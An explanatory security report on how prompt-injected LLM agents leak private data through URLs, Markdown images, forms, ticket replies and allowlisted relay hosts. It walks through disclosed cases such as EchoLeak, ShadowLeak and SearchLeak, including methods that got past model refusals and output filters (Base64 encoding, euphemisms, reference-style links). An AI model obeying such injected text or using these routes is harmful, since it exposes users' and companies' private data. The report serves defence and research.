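# How Data Leaves LLM Agents: Email, Webhooks, Ticket Replies and URLs That an Outsider Can Read

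## When does something an agent does become an exit for data?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, open a web page or send a message. The model fills in each tool's parameters, such as a recipient or a search term. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes some intermediate reasoning and a structured tool call, then pauses while the surrounding software runs the call. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks the next step.

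A customer of an online shop files a ticket about a missing refund. The shop's support agent reads the ticket, looks up the order in the shop's database and posts a reply. In one ordinary task, the agent has read text from a stranger, opened private records and written something the stranger will read.

Developers used to write separate code for each connection between a model and a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that with a common standard. A developer puts data behind an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as clients, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The MCP documentation gives local files, databases and search engines as typical things to connect. Monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

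Because servers are easy to connect, users combine servers from several makers in one session, often without anyone having reviewed the combination. The protocol's maintainers therefore attribute risk to the session rather than to any single server (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). An email search tool is fairly harmless alongside a calculator, but not alongside a tool that can open any web address.

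### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a ticket, web page or email, so that the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

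*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups both attacks with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In every case one channel carries both data and commands, and an attacker passes off data as commands. Engineers contained the older attacks by changing the structure of the channel. A parameterised SQL query fixes the form of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database never parses that input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell the parts apart, but English has no such grammar. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever a "next token".

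Developers label the text they feed to a model, for example as the user's request or a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far short in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only from the label's effect on the activations.

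The researchers ran these classifiers over a short conversation about gardening, using an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels and 83% with no labels. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the score was still 85%, so style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 test attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

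Models do not always comply with injected instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the coding tool Claude Code with its automatic approval mode on. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against the July 2026 product versions. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent runs by following a project's own test instructions.

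His caution seems right even though the result is good, because the test covered 72 scenarios and an attacker can write others. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that defences inside the model provide no guarantee, not that they always fail. Anyone deciding what a stranger may see therefore has to plan for cases where the model complies with an attacker.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had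 permission, and the billing data was lost, although the user had no right to touch it.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from its own installation, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only rights that the user already held.

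An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has authority over a mailbox or a database, and a web page with no such authority can steer how the agent uses it. Lan and colleagues note that Hardy's compiler confused two sources of permission, whereas an agent cannot reliably tell what its user intended, because the user's request and the fetched page reach the model as one undivided text. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" for this reason, and says engineers can only limit the damage, whereas they can repair a classical confused deputy.

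He passes on one rule for doing so, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A support agent reading a customer's ticket would then see only what that customer may see. That is enough to answer a question about the customer's own refund, but not to do tasks that draw on other people's records, which are often why a company bought the agent.

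### Three conditions, then five

Willison calls three capabilities a "lethal trifecta" when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. His example is the MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can view. Willison's post describes a reported exploit rather than a known theft, and it mentions no specific fix.

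The theft fails if the agent lacks access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to communicate externally. Willison holds that external communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove because the agent loses the least usefulness. Agents commonly exist to work with private data, and those that read email, tickets or the web can hardly avoid untrusted content. Ordinary software can also restrict where data may go without relying on a model's judgment. For this reason, he approves of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Past fixes support his view too. His 2025 post lists flaws of this type in products from ChatGPT to Slack, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by restricting how data could leave.

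But "easiest" only means easier than the alternatives, and the same post calls the ways a tool might communicate externally "almost limitless". It is easy to close one of them but hard to know that none remains. The support agent also cannot give up external communication altogether, since its job is to answer strangers.

A finer breakdown helps at this point. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the condition for a successful leak as

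S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for the following:

- S: the agent has access to a secret.
- T: a trigger activates the malicious behaviour.
- A: the agent has authority to propose or execute an action.
- E: the system allows some path out.
- R: an adversary can receive or decode the result.

Matsuoka describes agents that carry a hidden malicious rule, planted in the model or its memory, and T is the moment when something activates that rule. A plain indirect prompt injection has no such rule, and the hostile text itself acts as the trigger. In both settings, "and" joins all five terms, so making any one of them false stops the leak.

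For the support agent, S fails if it cannot query customer records, and T fails if it never reads a hostile ticket. Removing the agent's posting tool makes A fail, and blocking outbound web requests makes E fail for those requests. If the agent's reply becomes a note that only staff can open, R fails, even though the agent has followed the attacker's instructions exactly.

Willison's external communication thus splits into A, E and R, and a company can get one right while overlooking another. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, came with an allowlist, which blocked every destination not on it. The list included Anthropic's own programming interface. Willison reported in January 2026 that researchers at PromptArmor had shown that injected text could make the agent upload a user's files there under the attacker's account key, which let the attacker collect them. Anthropic had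 deliberately permitted the path but overlooked who could read what arrived. Willison's entry doesn't mention a fix.

One refinement is missing from Matsuoka's formula. An agent normally has several ways to act outwardly, so the last three terms need an index, with ∨ for "or":

S ∧ T ∧ ((A₁ ∧ E₁ ∧ R₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ E₂ ∧ R₂) ∨ …)

Making S or T false blocks every path at once, while making E₁ false blocks only the first. A defender who works on paths and readers therefore has to find all of them. From here on, this report focuses on paths (E) and readers (R).

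### Exits and their observers

An exit is any effect of the agent's activity whose content or occurrence an outsider can observe. An outsider is anyone not entitled to the data, which can include a colleague. For example, posting a salary figure to a company-wide channel exposes it to outsiders because most employees have no right to see it, while posting the date of the office party there does not.

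"Effect" is broader than "tool call". If the agent posts a link in a chat, the chat program may fetch the page to show a preview. That fetch is an effect of the agent's activity, even though the agent never requested the page. "Occurrence" matters because the fact that a request was made, or its timing, can reveal private information even when the request contains none.

Whether an action is an exit therefore depends on facts outside the agent, such as who can open a ticket or who owns a domain. Tool descriptions aren't enough to determine this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a label, `openWorldHint`, that a server uses to declare whether a tool deals with external entities. The protocol's maintainers stress that the label is a hint, that nothing enforces it, and that an untrusted server can give a false value. Even an accurate label doesn't identify who will read the output, so somebody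 has to list the exits by hand.

The observer is the particular outsider who can read a given exit. Six kinds cover most cases:

| Observer | What this outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Ticket submitter | Public replies on the ticket, and notifications about them |
| Message recipient | The subject, body and attachments of an email or chat message |
| Operator of a requested server | The address the agent requested, the time, and any data in the request, all of which server logs can keep |
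| Co-tenant of a shared service | Files or records that land in an account or workspace the co-tenant controls |
| Reader of a public page | Public issues, comments and pull requests |
| Observer of network traffic | Usually the destination, timing and size of a connection, and its content if it lacks encryption |

Some of these positions are harder to reach than others. Anyone can operate a server by renting a domain name, but watching network traffic requires access to some point along its route. One output can also have several observers. A ticket reply that is also sent by email and contains an image may reach the submitter, anyone copied on the email and the operator of the image's server.

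The observer can change while the agent stays the same. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that Willison described in September 2025, is an example. Salesforce's interface still allowed images from a domain whose registration had lapsed. In a demonstration, researchers from Noma Security registered the domain and received data about sales leads in their server logs. Salesforce has since corrected its list of allowed domains and added a control on the links its agent may generate.

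### Reading an output and influencing it

An outsider can influence some outputs without being able to read them, and those outputs are not exits. David C imagines a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate has changed the score, but only the recruiter can see it. In the GitHub case, the pull request was an exit because the person who filed the hostile issue could open it and read the private material in it.

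An action can easily become an exit for data. Suppose the recruiter's software emails an invitation whenever a score passes some threshold. The candidate learns from the email's arrival that the score passed. If the hidden text had tied the score to something private, such as whether a certain rival was already on the shortlist, the invitation would reveal the answer. The leak is slow, at one yes or no per application, but a filter on the email's wording would never find it, because the wording is always the same.

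An injection can also influence an agent when every exit is closed. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, warns that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. An output that no outsider can read today may also reach one later. If the support agent writes a staff-only note and a second agent later summarises the ticket's history in an email to the customer, that email can include information from the note.

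## What does an agent disclose when it requests a URL?

The shop's support agent might check a courier's website before replying about a missing parcel. To open the page, it has to send the courier's server a URL, which can contain other information besides the page's location. Websites commonly record requested URLs in their analytics and server logs, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

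### The parts of a URL and who sees them

Suppose a customer named Zoë Hart has order number #48213. Both are invented, and so is the courier's site, since nobody can register a name ending in `.example`. The agent requests this URL:

```
https://parcels.example/track/status?name=Zo%C3%AB%20Hart&order=%2348213#latest
```

URLs allow only a limited set of characters. Software replaces any other character with a percent sign and the value of each of its bytes, so a space becomes `%20` and ë, which takes two bytes, becomes `%C3%AB`. This percent-encoding hides nothing, because anyone can reverse it. The courier's server then adds a line like this to its access log:

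```
203.0.113.7 - - [07/Oct/2026:10:14:32 +0000] "GET /track/status?name=Zo%C3%AB%20Hart&order=%2348213 HTTP/1.1" 200 512 "-" "ShopAgent/1.0"
```

From left to right, the line gives the network address of the requesting machine, the time, the request, a success code (200), the size of the reply, a dash where a referring page would appear, and the name of the requesting software. The customer's name and order number are now in a file on someone else's computer. An attacker only needs a server that keeps a log, because the server would normally write a similar line even if the page didn't exist, with the error code 404 instead of 200.

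The log line lacks `#latest` because that part is the fragment, which a browser uses to jump to a place within a page and doesn't send to the server. The # in the order number had to become `%23` for the same reason. A bare # would have started the fragment there, and the order number would have stayed on the agent's machine.

| Part | In the example | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | `parcels.example` | DNS servers, observers of network traffic, and the site |
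| Path | `/track/status` | The site, through its logs and analytics |
| Query string | `name=…&order=…` | The site, through its logs and analytics |
| Fragment | `latest` | Only the requesting program, unless a script on the page sends it on |

HTTPS encrypts the path and query string in transit, so an internet provider can't read them, but the site receiving the request can. A company proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection also sees the whole URL.

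When a browser follows a link or loads an image from another site, it can also send that site the current page's address in a Referer header (the misspelling is in the standard). Browsers used to send the full address, including the query string. By default, the major ones now send other sites only the part up to the hostname, but a site can choose a looser policy. This limit doesn't apply to analytics scripts, which run inside the page, can read its full address and often send it to another company.

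A hostname can also carry private data. Before connecting, the agent's machine sends the hostname to a DNS resolver, a server that looks up its numeric address. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the domain's name server, which the domain's owner controls. A lookup of `order-48213.parcels.example` therefore gives the owner the order number before the agent makes any web request.

Each part of a hostname between the dots can hold at most 63 characters, and the whole name about 250, so leaking a long document through DNS would take many lookups. But if a firewall looks up a hostname before blocking the connection, the lookup has already sent out any data in the name.

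### Why reading a page sends data

Web software fetches a page with a GET request. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe", which means that the sender isn't requesting any change on the server. Developers often label page-fetching tools "read-only" for the same reason. Neither term describes what information the request discloses to the server.

The distinction matters when a company decides which actions need a person's approval. Notion, which makes an app for shared documents and databases, advises customers to require confirmation for connected tools that are not read-only. Under that rule alone, a tool that can fetch any URL would count as read-only and run without confirmation. Notion does treat fetching as potentially dangerous, because it has a separate approval step for suspicious links.

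A URL can also carry a fair amount of text. The HTTP standard recommends that software support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough for roughly a thousand words of English after encoding. An agent that is allowed to read any web page is effectively also allowed to send short messages to any web server.

### ShadowLeak and the request from OpenAI's cloud

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent read that email and a genuine one from human resources. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email and opened a URL on the researchers' server with those details in the path.

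The agent at first refused a plain request to send personal data outside, and refused again when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. The researchers then questioned the agent about its tools and found one that opened web pages directly. When the email named that tool and told the agent to keep trying, some web requests got through, but not all of them included the personal data.

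The attack became reliable when the email told the model to convert the data to Base64 first, supposedly to protect it. Base64 is a reversible encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Radware reports that the attack then succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. The researchers believe the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string, though they inferred this from outside OpenAI's systems. Whether or not they are right, a filter that searches URLs for names and addresses will miss them once the model has encoded them.

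The request left from OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's web gateway and the monitoring software on its laptops could not inspect it. Earlier attacks had relied on the user's own program loading an image. Radware's researchers also found that ChatGPT restricted image addresses to trusted domains, but they saw no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. OpenAI confirmed the report to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*), and a Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in the wild. This is limited reassurance, because Radware's researchers also said such a theft would be nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. OpenAI has since described a rule that ChatGPT automatically opens only URLs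 already recorded in an independent web index.

### Search tools that accept URLs

A tool may be able to open web pages even if its name doesn't suggest it. Notion 3.0, released in September 2025, gave its agents a search tool that accepted either search terms or a URL. In a demonstration, researchers at the security company CodeIntegrity hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the PDF, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read a list of clients and their annual revenue, joined the entries into one string, and gave the search tool a URL containing it. The resulting request sent the list to the researchers' server.

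Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, suggested that Notion stop the search tool from accepting URLs. An agent under an attacker's control could still type the client list as search terms, but the list would then go to the search provider, a less dangerous observer, instead of the attacker.

Notion announced a different fix. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that the company improved its detection of hidden instructions and now requires a user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious or model-generated link. Administrators can also switch off the agents' web access. The approval step preserves a useful feature, but the user has to spot private data in a long URL, and ShadowLeak showed how easily a model can disguise that data.

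### The Jira ticket and the code editor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can connect it through MCP to Jira, a ticket tracker, and ask it to handle the tickets assigned to them. Many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from a customer support system. A stranger who emails the support address can then send text to an agent that has access to the company's source code.

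Marina Simakov tested this route in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025. Cursor declined a ticket's instruction to find API keys, which are secrets that give programs access to a service. When she replaced the term with the name of a fruit, Cursor found an access token in the repository and sent it out. The post describes leaking a secret by writing it in a comment on the ticket or by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the secret in a URL parameter.

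She then placed dummy Amazon cloud credentials in a file outside the project. Cursor's setting for protecting external files was on, but it did not stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor refused several requests, but after a reworded and encoded one, it found the credentials and prepared a URL containing them. It stopped there because the automatic approval mode was off as a precaution. Zenity Labs concludes that with the mode on, the credentials would have left without further approval.

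Cursor's team replied in June 2025 that this was a "known issue". It recommended reviewing every MCP server before installation and listing sensitive files in a `.cursorignore` file, but mentioned no fix. Zenity Labs regards the ignore file as a best-effort measure. The manual approval in the second test seems more useful, if the developer reads the URL before agreeing. However, many developers turn approval off because confirming every tool call is exhausting, according to the post.

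### Browser agents, forms and links

A browser agent clicks and types in a web browser, often while the user is logged in to email and other accounts. It can collect private data on one site and take it to another without a special connection to either.

In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, which is developing its own browsing agent, examined Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave its model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, they explain in a passage quoted by Willison. In the demonstration, a malicious Reddit comment led Comet to fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and reveal it in the comment box, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. The attacker didn't need a server because Reddit published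 the code.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. According to ToolsLib, Perplexity's fix two days later was incomplete, and Brave found that a further patch in August had not fully solved the problem either. That October, Chaikin and Sahib called the problem systemic across AI browsers in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet could read nearly invisible text in a screenshot and treat it as a command. The findings also covered the Fellou browser, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed the newly reported flaws.

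A form can transmit data before anyone submits it, because a script on the page can send the text to the server as someone types. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used this in a February 2025 demonstration against Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI replaced with ChatGPT agent later that year. Injected text led Operator to copy personal details from a page where the user was logged in and enter them in a form on another site. The form transmitted them immediately, so asking the user to confirm before the agent pressed "submit" would not have prevented the leak.

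URLs can also carry an attacker's instructions into an agent. Links to Microsoft Copilot can contain a parameter named `q`, whose text becomes the user's prompt. In January 2026, the security company Varonis described an attack called Reprompt that began with one click on such a link, as The Hacker News reported. The link led to Microsoft's real site, so checking the domain would not have exposed the attack.

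The prompt in the link made Copilot contact the attacker's server, which replied with another instruction. Each new instruction could be based on Copilot's previous answer, for example by asking for more sensitive details after learning the victim's industry, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would take. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to an initial request, and Varonis got around it by having Copilot perform each action twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report describes a hypothetical attack, not a known theft.

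### Disclosure without an attacker's instruction

All of these attacks depend on a model following instructions in a stranger's text. An agent can also reveal private information while doing what its user asked, because its searches and page visits reflect what it has read.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents that combine a company's documents with web searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a fictional shop, Lee's Market. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and includes it in a third search on another subject. Someone who sees all three searches can infer that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, even though no single search states this. The researchers call this the mosaic effect.

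They built 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer helps the agent find the next. Most chains alternated between synthetic company documents and a fixed collection of web pages. A second language model acted as an observer. It received the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents or the agent's final answer. In practice, such an observer might be a search provider, a proxy or a browser extension.

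The main measure counted a run as a leak if the observer recovered any private fact, even partly. Across six open-weight models, the leak rate ranged from 9.7% of runs for Gemma4-31B-IT to 42.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. This measure is loose, because it includes answers that the observer gave after being shown the private question. The observer stated a private fact unaided and fully correctly in 2.3% to 14.6% of runs.

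The researchers also designed the tasks to encourage leaks. When building the chains, they kept a linking question only if a model's trial searches contained the linking value. They describe the setting as an upper-bound-style stress test, and they did not have people check the leak judgments. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often an ordinary office agent leaks, but they show that harmless-looking queries can together reveal a private fact.

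Telling the agent to avoid revealing private information reduced Gemma's leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9%, but StepFun-3.5-Flash stayed at about 40%. Training changed leak rates more, and could raise or lower them. Training the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct only to complete the tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised its leak rate from 34.0% to 51.8%. Adding a penalty for leaks reduced the leak rate to 6.5%, with a success rate of 58.1%.

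The model trained with the penalty still searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. Its low leak rate depended partly on which model was the observer. On a sample of 100 tasks, the usual observer found leaks in 7.3% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%.

An internet provider or office network operator normally sees less than a search provider does. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied what such an observer could learn from the domains an agent visits and the timing and size of its traffic. They assumed the agent ran on the user's own machine or network, without a VPN or encrypted DNS. A research agent contacts roughly 70 to 140 domains for one request, so it leaves a much denser trail than a person browsing does.

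In the main experiment, GPT-4o received five example requests with the domains they produced, then tried to reconstruct 20 unseen requests from their domains. GPT-4 scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on several kinds of similarity. The paper's headline claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of certain kinds of knowledge in a prompt refers to these scores, not to the share of prompts recovered.

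| What the observer saw | Same task | Same type of source | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All full URLs | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 |
| All domains | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 10% of domains | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 2% of domains | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |

Even an observer who saw almost nothing scored well above zero, presumably because many research requests are similar, so the scores overstate how much the domains reveal. Comparing the scores for domains and full URLs is more informative. Seeing the full URLs helped most with identifying the subject of the request, which is usually the sensitive part, and HTTPS hides those URLs from a network observer.

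Repeated sessions also revealed facts about the user. The researchers simulated a week of browsing for synthetic people with 32 recorded traits, and the observer inferred up to 19 of the traits with high similarity scores. It did especially well on health insurance and employment status. Some traits were easier to infer than they would be in real life, because the researchers worked five of them into each person's requests.

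Jeong and colleagues also found that agents visit many sites they hardly need. Visiting a tenth as many domains lowered the quality score that a language model gave the agent's reports only from 8.55 to 8.54. Running the agent in a provider's cloud would hide the sites from the user's internet provider, but it would also hide them from the user's employer. ShadowLeak's requests escaped notice in this way.

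## How can data leave when the agent only writes an answer?

Taking away an agent's web tools does not stop all requests, because the program that displays its answer can make them too. Suppose the shop's support agent can't open web pages, and an employee asks it to summarise the day's tickets. Only the employee reads the summary, but if it includes an image, the employee's browser will try to fetch that image from whatever address the agent wrote.

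### How text becomes a request

Chat programs often let a model format its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. A link and an image differ by one exclamation mark:

```
[Parcel map](https://parcels.example/map?order=48213)
![Parcel map](https://parcels.example/map.png?order=48213)
```

The image sends the order number to the courier in four steps:

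1. The model writes the image's address, including the order number.
2. The chat program converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, where the image becomes an `<img>` tag.
3. The browser finds the tag and requests the address in order to draw the picture.
4. The image's server records the address in its log.

Willison calls this technique Markdown exfiltration. The attacker's server can return a one-pixel-wide image, so the user may notice nothing. An approval step for tool calls doesn't help, because the agent hasn't called a tool.

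The program that makes the request depends on what the agent writes and where the text appears:

| Output | What usually makes the request | Does someone have to click? |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The reader's browser | Yes |
| Image | The reader's browser or mail program | No |
| Link in a chat app with previews | The chat company's servers | No |

A link at least gives the reader a chance to look at the address first, although its label can hide a long one.

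### The browser's list of permitted hosts

A website can restrict image loading with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that it sends to the browser along with the page. The part that covers images is called `img-src`:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.shop.example
```

With this policy, the browser loads images only from the site itself (`'self'`) and from the shop's image server. An attacker can't get around the rule by rewording an injection, because the browser enforces it regardless of what the model writes. However, the rule restricts only where the browser sends its own requests, so data can still leak if an outsider can read it at a permitted host or if that host passes it on.

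Google's chatbot Bard had this problem in 2023, soon after it gained access to users' documents. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that Bard's policy allowed images only from google.com and its subdomains. But Google also lets customers run small programs on one of those subdomains, so an attacker could set up a program there to collect the data. The hostile instructions came from a document someone shared with the user. Google claimed to have fixed the reported flaw.

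### EchoLeak and the server that passed the request on

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the researchers got past each defence. They addressed the email's instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not catch them. They also made the email long and covered many office topics, such as employee leave and onboarding, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an ordinary question. Copilot then picked out the most sensitive item in its context and wrote it into a web address.

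Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers. But Markdown also allows a writer to put the address on a separate line, and the filter did not recognise this form:

```
![Parcel map][map]

[map]: https://parcels.example/map.png?order=48213
```

The browser still refused to load the image, because the researchers' server was not on Copilot's list of permitted hosts. They searched the permitted hosts for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, which was a permitted host, and Teams fetched the researchers' address, which contained the secret.

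In EchoLeak, Microsoft's server made the second request, so the browser's policy didn't apply to it. If the server had instead sent a redirect, which tells the browser to go to another address, the browser would have made the second request itself and checked the new host against the policy.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the flaw the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production. Their timeline records no exploitation outside the research, although that wording could suggest a real theft. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June, and confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia.

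### When the answer appears before the filter has finished

The list of permitted hosts that Ravia published also included bing.com. A year later, the security company Varonis used Bing to get data out of Copilot.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Like Reprompt, the attack starts when a user clicks a Microsoft link that contains a prompt. The prompt tells Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image URL.

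To defend against HTML in Copilot's answers, Microsoft wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes a browser show tags as text instead of acting on them. But the program displayed the answer while the model was still writing it and added the code block only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image.

The image's address pointed to Bing's search-by-image page, which fetches a picture from a given address and analyzes it. Bing's server then requested the researchers' address, which contained the email's title. Email titles can contain login codes, as the example in Varonis' report does.

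Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical, according to The Next Web. Microsoft has fixed it, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

Varonis advises companies to filter output when it is displayed and to treat any permitted host that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible way for data to leave. Both recommendations are sound, but the second is hard to follow with an allowlist as long as Copilot's. That list had dozens of entries, some covering every subdomain of a large service, and a hostname doesn't show which of its pages will fetch an outside URL.

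Monitoring can miss these relays as well. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out that an alert for unknown destinations would not have fired for either EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because the browser contacted only Microsoft services. It recommends decoding any web address nested inside a request to a trusted service. The resulting logs may contain the login codes and email subject lines that the attacker wanted, so the company has to protect them too.

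GitLab, a site for hosting and reviewing code, had a similar problem with its assistant, Duo. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (May 2025) describes instructions hidden in a public project. When a developer asked Duo about a file there, Duo collected code from a private project that the developer could open, encoded it in Base64 and put it in the address of an image.

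Duo also displayed its answers line by line, so the browser could treat a tag as active HTML before the program had determined whether the tag belonged inside a code block. GitLab cleaned the answers with DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML such as scripts but by default leaves ordinary images, links and forms in place. It would therefore have let the image through even if it had finished in time.

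Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com, and Legit Security confirms that the demonstrated attack no longer works.

### A permitted host that stores what it receives

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. That host also serves Google Forms, which lets anyone create a form and read the responses. A form's creator can make a link that fills in and submits an answer as soon as someone opens it.

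PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how the security company's researchers used such a link as an image address. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one unopened email contained hidden instructions. The assistant copied the contents of other emails into the link. When the browser tried to load the "image", it submitted the form, and Google Forms saved a new response even though the browser had sent only a GET request. The researchers then read the emails among the form's responses. An attacker would not have needed a server or a relay.

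A single answer leaked the full text of several emails in one test and parts of more than 40 in another. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman switched off the affected features the following Monday. It released further fixes through 11 January 2026, partly in response to additional findings.

A few months later, the same route worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI had by then extended to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a hostile email led Codex to send the contents of other emails to the researchers' Google Form. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time the details appeared a month later. Superhuman's case had been public since January, so one company's fix seems to do little to prompt others to check their own lists.

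Some vendors have been slower to accept that image loading is a flaw. According to Willison, a researcher reported in November 2025 that Google's code editor Antigravity could leak data through Markdown images, and Google classed this as intended behaviour. But Google's page for security researchers listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

Google took a simpler approach with AI Studio, its site for trying out models, which originally had no Content Security Policy. According to trackr.live, Google's immediate fix was to show image tags as text. This stops data from leaving through images without a list of allowed hosts to maintain, but users no longer see pictures in the answers, which matters little for a support agent that summarises tickets.

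### Agentforce after ForcedLeak

Salesforce has had to fix this kind of leak twice in Agentforce, its platform for business agents. The first fix followed ForcedLeak, an attack in which Noma Security researchers registered an expired domain that Salesforce still allowed. They submitted their instructions through Web-to-Lead, a public website form that puts prospective customers' details directly into a company's Salesforce records. When an employee asked Agentforce about that entry, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and added them to the address of an image on the researchers' domain.

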